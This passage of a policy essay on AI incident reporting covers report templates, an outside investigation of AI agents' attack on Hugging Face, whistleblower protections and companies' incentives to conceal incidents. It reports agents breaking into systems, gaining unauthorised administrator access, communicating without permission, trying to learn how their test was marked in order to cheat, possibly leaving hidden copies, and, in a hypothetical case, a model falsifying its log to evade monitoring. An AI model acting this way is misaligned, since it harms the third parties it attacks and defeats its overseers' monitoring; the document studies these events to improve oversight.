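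Official forms cover only some of this. California's requires little more than a date and a short description. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for the chain of events and, in the final report, the root cause. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, introduced a draft template that providers of high-risk systems can use to prepare. The Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's.

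The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* is instead meant to let countries record incidents in the same way and compare them. The OECD says its staff cut 88 possible fields to 29, seven of which are compulsory. Frequency was one test for keeping a field, and two of the four sources the staff studied were collections of AI incidents drawn largely from public reports. The framework also accepts reports from people outside the developer. Those who work for the developer or deployer can add what their employer did to stop or reduce the harm, according to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*.

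The OECD's standard categories make it easier to compare hundreds of incidents, but the chain of events and root cause in an EU report explain a single incident better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a standard set of information with adjustments for each sector, which would serve both purposes. For now, a developer can add the date it became aware of the incident and the safeguards in force, even if the form has no box for them.

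### How to be uncertain without being vague

A company seldom knows the whole story when it writes its first report, and it may be tempted to write something that can't turn out to be false. Suppose an agent in a test has logged in to a parcel company's server. The developer might tell the regulator:

> One of our models may have interacted unexpectedly with a third-party system. We have no evidence of significant impact and are still investigating.

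This would fit almost any incident. With the same knowledge, the developer could have written:

> On 3 March, between 14:10 and 16:45 UTC, an agent running version 2.3 of our model logged in to a parcel company's server with a password it had found online. We noticed this on 9 March. The agent opened at least 12 customer files. We have searched 40 of the 65 test runs from that day, so the number may rise. We do not yet know whether it copied any files. We have stopped the tests, saved the logs and told the parcel company. We will write again by 17:00 UTC on 12 March.

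The second version admits to more ignorance than the first, but the regulator can see which facts might change and when to expect news.

"No evidence" is a particularly risky phrase because it can mean either that staff searched everything or that nobody has looked. OpenAI's email to Services Australia used it about credentials, and the claim proved wrong. A company that uses the phrase should also say what it searched.

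When the facts change, the company should repeat the old statement, correct it and explain whether anyone needs to do something different:

> This corrects our report of 10 March, in which we wrote that the agent opened at least 12 customer files. It opened 31 and copied nine of them. We found the additional files in the 25 runs we had not yet searched. The parcel company now needs to warn the customers in all 31 files.

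Replacing the old text without comment would be less embarrassing, but someone who had acted on the first version might never learn that it was wrong.

### What lawyers may want to leave out

A company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible, because a regulator or a claimant could use the report against it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, accepts that developers are reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure, and suggests legal protection for those that take part in reporting.

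Part of the lawyers' advice is sound. The report should leave out an engineer's early opinion that the company was careless, which may be wrong and which the regulator doesn't need. It should describe what the system and the staff did and leave the question of fault to others.

A short report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. After Cruise omitted from a crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The omission probably damaged the company more than the full facts would have. IAPS suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would give lawyers a reason to advise candour.

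Keeping the facts in a lawyer's file may not protect the company either. In 2020, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission the report.

It makes sense for lawyers to check that the report meets legal duties and makes no unsupported claims about blame. An engineer who has seen the logs should then read the final version and confirm that it doesn't mislead.

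### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Even an honest company may misunderstand its own incident, and it benefits from explanations that make its products look safe. Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. The report was also less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the planned two days, because they realized with each draft of their report how much evidence they still lacked.

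| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | These covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public account would have been based on less than a third of the activity. According to Cotra in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigators learned on the second-to-last day that some records were unreliable. They found false entries that were small and easy to spot, but could not rule out others.

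The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Early accounts had given the number of models instead. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents were built on two models, as OpenAI had announced, while KQED cited a Bloomberg report of three. The investigators also found that there were two, with the research model accounting for about 95% of the agents. But a single model can run as thousands of agents at once, so readers could not infer the number of agents from the number of models. Cotra herself had assumed that there were only a few agents.

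The investigators also found that most of the agents were trying to learn how their test was marked. The accepted explanation had been that they were looking for the answers, but they already had a way to produce those. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admits to having repeated the earlier explanation since July. To prevent another attack, a developer would have to do more than hide its answer keys better, because that would leave the agents' main reason for attacking in place.

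### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would help.

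Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes critics asking why the investigators had only six days and could not examine the agents' earlier escapes. The end date is at least as troubling, because OpenAI's report says that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents left hidden copies of themselves running, though he doubted that they had. An outside investigation of that week might have settled the question.

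OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators' private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also removed some details about how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is useful because the investigators could have withheld it if OpenAI had cut too much.

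They describe several other limits. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR asked in July for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the team interviewed nine researchers and eventually saw most of the transcripts, but it wasn't given access to run the models or search the training data, which it would most need to work out why the model behaved as it did.

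The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of computing credits for the work. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The criticism of the scope is fair, but the report is more than OpenAI's version of events. OpenAI had no legal duty to invite the team and could have refused the second and third visits, which produced many of the most embarrassing findings. The bigger problem is that another company could refuse such visits.

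Outsiders without access to a developer's systems can sometimes find things too. The Next Web reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised activity. They traced more than 15,000 edits. But people searching the web can see only what agents leave in public.

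Politicians can ask for more information. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senators conducting an inquiry have more authority than a research group but less technical expertise, and they have no particular reason to avoid assigning blame.

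### How aviation investigates accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes charge of the investigation whether or not the airline invites it.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The developer and the investigators, by agreement | The NTSB |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Legal power to enter premises, inspect equipment and demand records and testimony |
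| Who controls publication | The developer can remove non-public information | The NTSB, though the law protects some trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
| Use in lawsuits | No special protection | Claimants cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause to win damages |
| Follow-up | Outside the scope | The NTSB makes recommendations and tracks whether their recipients adopt them |

The NTSB's job is to prevent future accidents. It cannot fine anyone, and regulators and courts handle fault separately. This makes it easier for pilots and engineers to talk openly, although their employers may still face lawsuits based on the underlying facts.

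The NTSB relies on experts from the manufacturers and airlines it investigates because they understand the aircraft best, which gives those companies some influence over the work. But the NTSB doesn't let them send lawyers as their representatives, and it writes the conclusions itself. Investigators of an AI incident will likewise need the developer's engineers.

The NTSB has also investigated AI systems. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. About two months later, the NTSB published its first facts. Twenty months after the crash, it reported that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and it criticised the company's safety management as well as the inattentive human operator.

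Twenty months would be too long for many AI incidents, because by then the developer might have replaced the model several times. METR suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts, followed by a fuller one that could take weeks or months. International aviation rules similarly call for a preliminary report within 30 days.

CSET has proposed an independent agency for AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also compares frontier AI to aviation and nuclear power, but its mandatory regime would cover only deployed systems. It would therefore be poorly suited to the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased model did most of the damage.

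### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's September brief recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. This would fix the main weakness of the METR and Redwood Research investigation if the law let the investigators set the scope. If developers could choose the investigator and write the questions, the requirement would add little to what OpenAI did voluntarily.

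Capacity is a harder problem because few people can do this work and it takes a lot of resources. The Hugging Face team needed six days and a great deal of computing power to answer seven questions about one attack. Governments would have to reserve full investigations for a few cases a year, such as a break-in at another organisation or an agent taking over its developer's own systems. A small public body with legal powers could hire specialists from groups like METR when it needed them.

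GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. In the Hugging Face case, most of the transcripts were missing a little activity. They also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and the investigators had to estimate the timings because OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. Developers should keep complete, timestamped records where agents cannot alter them, and should keep the model in a form that approved investigators can run.

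A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping records, because Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August. Customers' conversations contain private information, so the rule could at first cover only tests and internal use.

Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix their failures, that someone check whether those plans are carried out, and that the lessons be shared with the whole industry. OpenAI has published a plan that covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but only OpenAI can decide how much of it to complete. A regulator could ask for a completion date for each fix and a test showing that it works.

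Sharing the lessons would take little effort and could help other developers immediately. For example, the creators of the hacking test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Any company that uses the test could remove those tasks before running it again.

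## How an individual can report an incident

An employee who learns that their company has concealed a dangerous incident can usually tell the government without the company's permission. Whether the law protects their job depends on who they are, what they believe has happened and whom they tell. Contractors often have less protection than employees. Users and outside researchers have no job at the company to lose, but few of the bodies that accept their reports are required to act on them.

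If someone's life is in danger, any of these people should call the police before doing anything else.

### Notes, files and a lawyer

An employee should first write down what they saw and when, ideally the same day. The note should name the model, describe what it did, list who knew, and separate what the employee saw from what colleagues told them. A private notebook is safer than a work laptop, which the company can search and take back. But detailed technical notes may breach the employee's contract, so a page of dates and names is better than a long account.

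A person who copies confidential files in case someone deletes the evidence can lose their legal protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists taking documents out of the company's IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". American courts often consider how an employee got the documents, whether the report needed them and who saw them. Someone who gives the attorney general one memo that they received at work has a much better case than someone who downloads a folder of test transcripts. A large download also gives the company another reason to dismiss the employee, and the transcripts may reveal unfixed security flaws or customers' data.

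The employee can instead record the name and location of each file so that an investigator can demand the files. A lawyer can also write to the company asking it to preserve the records, which makes deleting them legally risky.

That lawyer should not work for the company, because the company's lawyers have to act in its interest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, recommends in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) getting independent advice before raising a serious concern, even internally. One federal law protects people who report securities violations, but AIWI points out that the US Supreme Court has limited it to those who have told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so someone who tells only their manager doesn't qualify.

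AIWI also cites research in which more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally. This is weak evidence that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, since most people probably tell their employer first. But it shows that retaliation often begins before any regulator is involved.

Legal advice can be expensive and may take several days to arrange. AIWI can refer people to lawyers who work for free. It also runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent technical experts a question without revealing confidential information, which could help someone who isn't sure whether what they saw was serious.

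### Reporting inside the company

Telling someone inside the company is often the quickest way to get a dangerous system stopped. An employee who does this may also learn that the company has already reported the incident. However, reporting internally also warns anyone who wants to hide the evidence, so an employee who suspects senior managers of concealment might reasonably skip this step. Neither California nor the EU requires people to report internally first.

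OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. AIWI judged the January 2026 version the most comprehensive in the industry. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable. OpenAI's staff and contractors can go to a manager, to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a website where they can stay anonymous and still answer questions.

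OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from "AI safety concerns". It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some kinds of cases, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Its process for safety concerns has no such time limits, and OpenAI does not consider it a formal investigation. Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can take the matter to a committee of the board.

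An employee who thinks OpenAI has missed a legal reporting deadline should report it as misconduct, which includes breaking the law. If they report it as a safety concern instead, Compliance may conclude that the right people have already made a business decision about it.

AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations. But the policy includes no way to appeal, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give people who use their anonymous channel. OpenAI may send those updates anyway, but an employee who has read only the policy wouldn't know to ask for them.

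### Going to a regulator

OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact an outside authority at any time without telling the company. A regulator may be able to demand documents, and California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident. But a regulator may take months to act, or decide that the incident broke no law.

The main protections differ in whom they cover and whom a person can tell:

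| | Who has protection | What they must reasonably believe | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or it has broken SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same protected group who can investigate or fix the problem |
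| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Someone has broken a law, including SB 53 | Any government or law-enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, former staff, job applicants and others | Someone has breached EU law, including the AI Act | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases |
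| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Someone has broken a federal law on AI, failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or left advanced AI open to theft | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |

It is unclear which employees SB 53's own protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could limit them to a few safety specialists or extend them to everyone who works on information security. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the law leaves out thousands of low- and mid-level staff. That may be right for dangers that break no law, but the text of SB 53 on FindLaw expressly preserves the general whistleblower law, so a junior programmer is protected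 when disclosing that the company failed to file a required report.

SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage is also high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was big enough. This overstates the problem a little, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is. Still, someone who can't estimate the number of deaths may decide to stay quiet. New York's general law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety and has no such threshold.

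If a California developer dismisses an employee who made a protected report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues. The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large frontier developer. The employee's own lawsuit is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

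This burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the allegation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

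In the EU, the whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Before then, it covered AI incidents only if they also involved matters such as privacy or product safety. Countries apply the directive through their own laws, and some may be late to add the AI Act to theirs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

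The AI Office launched its own whistleblower tool in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, including contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. In California, by contrast, LawAI found no requirement that the attorney general or Cal OES keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the European tool too, but Californian law may not cover reports to a foreign authority, and EU law may not protect the engineer's job in California.

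### Non-disclosure agreements and the press

A non-disclosure agreement generally can't stop an employee from reporting a crime. SB 53 bans frontier developers from making contracts that prevent disclosures the law protects. SEC rules forbid companies from using agreements to keep people from contacting the SEC. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

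These exceptions are less useful if no law has been broken, and they don't cover disclosures to journalists. Agreements can deter even people who have a legal right to speak. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate hearing that people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. According to the Public Press, SB 53 doesn't mention the loss of shares, though taking them away because of a protected report would probably still count as retaliation.

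The law offered Kokotajlo little help at the time, but OpenAI backed down over his shares after news coverage. The press can also warn people when a regulator has failed to. However, going to the press should usually be a last resort, because California does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and OpenAI treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

The EU protects public disclosure in three situations. The first is when the person has already reported the matter to an authority, or to the company and then an authority, and no appropriate action followed in time. The second is when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger. The third is when they have good reason to think that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority would not deal with the matter properly, for example because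 someone might destroy the evidence. An employee should ask a lawyer which of these applies before talking to a journalist.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons filed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, so employees cannot yet rely on the original bill or the amendment.

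The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would help most with dangers that are not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. Under the bill, they would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and get their job back with double back pay. A contract could not waive these rights or force the person into arbitration first.

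But the bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who illegally copied files might still lose protection. Its definition of an AI violation covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so someone who reported a missed SB 53 deadline would have to rely on California's protections unless there was also a substantial and specific danger.

Congress could weaken those California protections by replacing SB 53. A House package that Saxena described in September would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. If it removed the duty to report incidents to Cal OES, employees could no longer get protection by reporting a breach of that duty, so the replacement would need its own whistleblower protections.

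### An incident filed as research

Suppose an engineer in California works on data storage for a large frontier developer. On Tuesday 13 October 2026, she finds an internal research note about an incident on Monday 5 October. Staff had been using a frontier model for ordinary programming when it began planning an attack on an electricity company's control systems, and it falsified its activity log so that the monitoring team wouldn't notice. Researchers stopped the model and filed the episode as an interesting finding about "monitor evasion".

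She thinks this is a critical safety incident under SB 53's deception clause. Calling it research does not change that, because nobody was running an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. If the company discovered the incident on 5 October, its report to Cal OES is due by 20 October.

The engineer writes down the note's title, location, date and authors, but does not download the model's transcript. She speaks to a lawyer on Wednesday. On Thursday 15 October, she writes to the company's compliance team and marks her message as a possible violation of law:

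> I have read a research note about a model that falsified its activity log on 5 October. I believe this may be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Has the company reported it to Cal OES? If not, I think the report is due by 20 October. Please preserve the logs and transcript, and let me know by Monday who is reviewing this.

If the company followed OpenAI's time limits, it would aim to acknowledge her message by Monday 19 October, but she might not get an update until 14 November. That would be 25 days after the legal deadline, which is why her message includes the date.

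She should be careful about going outside the company before 20 October. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her for reporting a danger, and the company has not yet missed its deadline, so there may be no violation for her to report. A member of the safety team could go to the attorney general immediately if they reasonably believed that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

On 21 October, compliance tells her that the event was "just research" and that nobody has filed a report. She now has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53. She can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline and send a report to Cal OES, which counts as a government agency under the general law. LawAI argues that this protection covers the incident itself as well as the failure to report it. She would stay protected even if a court later decided the deception clause did not apply, as long as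 her belief was reasonable.

Under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will introduce in January, a report could have been due on 8 October, before she saw the note.

### Contractors and evaluators

Contractors often do the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, but SB 53 does not protect them, although early drafts did. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that developers worried about insiders revealing trade secrets and that protecting too many people could lead to abuse. That is a fair argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a much weaker one against protecting a contractor who sends a confidential report to the attorney general.

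Someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue that they are an employee. New York's general law and the EU directive both cover contractors. Separate federal protections for contractors' staff may also apply to companies that do business with the US government, so it is worth asking a lawyer about them.

Even if an outside testing company cannot punish its own evaluator for reporting a violation, the developer could still end that company's contract. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for their work, so Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave contracted evaluators unprotected.

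Evaluators should negotiate their rights before testing begins. The contract could let them keep their own records, call a named contact at the developer at any hour, and report a serious danger to specified authorities. If they discover an incident, they can tell their own company and the developer's security team first, then set a date for checking whether the developer has warned any victims. An employee of Irregular who thought Google was taking too long to warn victims after the Gemini break-ins would probably have had no protection under SB 53 for telling the authorities.

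### Classified information

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted for national security reasons. A company can't classify an incident by marking it confidential. But employees and evaluators may see classified material while working for an intelligence agency or the military. In the United States, some information about designing nuclear weapons is also restricted from the moment anyone produces it, which matters to people who test what information models can provide about such weapons.

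Sending classified details to Cal OES, the attorney general's hotline, the AI Office or a journalist can be a crime, even if the report is true and important. A lawyer generally needs a security clearance and permission to see the details, but an employee can ask a lawyer about the procedure without revealing them.

In the United States, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within and has some independence from its leaders. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the person who reported it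 can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for contacting them securely.

This route is narrow because an urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity. A developer's failure to report a runaway agent might not qualify, even if some of the evidence was classified. Someone working on a military contract could try the Pentagon's inspector general instead. The EU directive leaves classified information to other EU and national rules, so people in Europe need advice on their own country's law.

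### Users and outside researchers

A user who sees an AI product do something dangerous should save the conversation, the date and time, the model's name and a list of any files it changed. They should then tell the developer. Many products have a button for flagging a bad answer, but those reports may not reach an investigator quickly. For serious harm, the user should report through the developer's support form or security address and ask for a reference number. A researcher should also check the developer's rules on testing, because breaking into other people's accounts to prove a flaw exists can be illegal.

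An outsider who wants someone other than the developer to know has several further options:

| Channel | Who can use it | Can they be anonymous? | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaints tool | People and organisations, for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | No | The Office reviews it in confidence and may forward it to a national authority |
| EU channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | No | The Commission examines a signed complaint against the model's provider |
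| Cal OES portal | Anyone | Reports are confidential | The agency can review it but does not have to |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Yes | Editors decide whether to publish it |

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the EU complaints tool mainly covers products whose maker also trained the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Someone harmed by a small company's app would normally have to complain to a national authority instead.

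Members of the public also can't use the tool to complain that a developer failed to report a serious incident under Article 55. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the tool excludes the rules for general-purpose models. A company that builds on the model can complain through the downstream channel, and an insider can use the whistleblower tool. An independent researcher with no professional connection to the provider can use neither. They can still write to the AI Office, but they can't file a formal complaint.

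In California, someone who reports an incident through the Cal OES portal could also send a copy of the report to the attorney general. Patients harmed by medical software can report it using the FDA's voluntary form.

Public databases keep a record that the company does not control and help researchers find similar cases, but their operators can't order a repair or compensate anyone. The AI Incident Database usually requires a link to a published account, so a user may have to publish one or persuade a journalist to investigate. A news story could also get the incident into the OECD's AI incident monitor. Researchers may have plenty to publish without inside access, as those who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki did. If a security flaw is still open, they should wait to publish until the owner of the affected system has had time to repair it, because criminals can read the database.

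## Why companies and employees conceal incidents

A company that reports an incident usually faces legal fees, lost sales and extra staff work straight away. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as people who might otherwise be harmed or a competitor whose model has the same fault. A company that considers only its own costs may therefore keep quiet even when a report would save others far more than it costs the company.

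People conceal an incident when they know about it and decide to withhold all or an important part of it from those who need to know. People may also stay silent because they haven't noticed an incident, and OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case may have been due to slowness rather than secrecy.

### What a company can lose by reporting

A company's most obvious reason to conceal an incident is to avoid liability. A report gives a victim's lawyer the dates, a likely cause and perhaps proof that the company knew about a weakness. Without a report, the victim may never learn whom to sue. None of the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July 2026 had noticed Claude's break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have avoided any claim from them by saying nothing.

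But candour can reduce claims. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes to patients and offering compensation, and the rate of lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Claims may have been falling across the state anyway, so the policy probably caused only part of the drop. Patients may also forgive a hospital they know more readily than a company would forgive a stranger whose AI agent broke into its servers.

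A company may also worry that disclosing an incident will lower its share price or, if it is privately held, its valuation. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but many AI incidents fall outside that requirement. If a company can reasonably call an incident immaterial, these rules don't require it to disclose the incident and risk alarming investors.

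*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. Such a definition would make it harder for a listed company to argue that a large failure was immaterial, but none of the examples clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company.

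Reporting can also help competitors. A detailed account may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and customers may switch to a company that concealed a similar incident. The first company to report is at the greatest disadvantage, because outsiders can't tell whether its models are more dangerous than others or its staff are just more honest. A legal duty to report that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

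A developer may fear a shutdown more than any fine, since a halt could delay a new model while competitors catch up. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene in certain powerful systems, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear of automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

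Regulators can't rule out stopping a system, because some reported systems will be too dangerous to leave running. But they could publish the conditions for ordering a halt and what a developer would have to show before restarting. Companies would then have less reason to overestimate the consequences of reporting an incident.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a company counts only its own costs. It will report an incident if:

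R < q(C + F)

R is the cost of reporting, and q is the chance that others will find out if the company stays silent. C is the company's loss if they do, and F is the fine for failing to report. The left side is the cost the company is sure to pay if it reports, and the right side is the average cost of staying silent.

In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million. If the company concealed the incident and others found out, it would lose $60 million, because customers would be angry about the secrecy as well as the incident. It would also pay a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

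If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs an average of 0.2 × $61 million, or $12.2 million. That is less than the $20 million cost of reporting, so the company stays silent. At 40%, the average cost of silence is $24.4 million and the company reports. The two costs are equal at about 33%.

This table shows what happens if one thing changes and the rest of the first example stays the same:

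| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $12.2m | Stay silent |
| The chance of discovery doubles to 40% | $20m | $24.4m | Report |
| The cost of reporting halves | $10m | $12.2m | Report |
| The fine doubles to $2m | $20m | $12.4m | Stay silent |
| The fine rises to $41m | $20m | $20.2m | Report |

With these figures, doubling the fine makes almost no difference, because the fine is small compared with the other losses and the company will probably never pay it.

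The model leaves out everyone else's losses. If a report would save other companies $100 million, the formula omits that amount, although it is society's main reason to want the report. The model also leaves out conscience, although some people report because they think they should, whatever the consequences for themselves.

It also treats the company as one person who knows all the figures. Nobody knows the chance of discovery, and a manager who wants to keep quiet will probably guess too low. That manager's interests may also differ from the company's, because someone whose bonus depends on launching a product this month may have left by the time the secret comes out.

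Finally, the company in the model either reports or stays silent. Real companies can tell part of the story, as Cruise did.

### How Cruise left out the worst part of a crash

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car failed to detect that she was underneath it, tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

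Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators about the crash. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) published, found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the briefings began the next day. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. After one meeting, an employee wrote "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", according to the programmer Dan Luu's published notes on the report.

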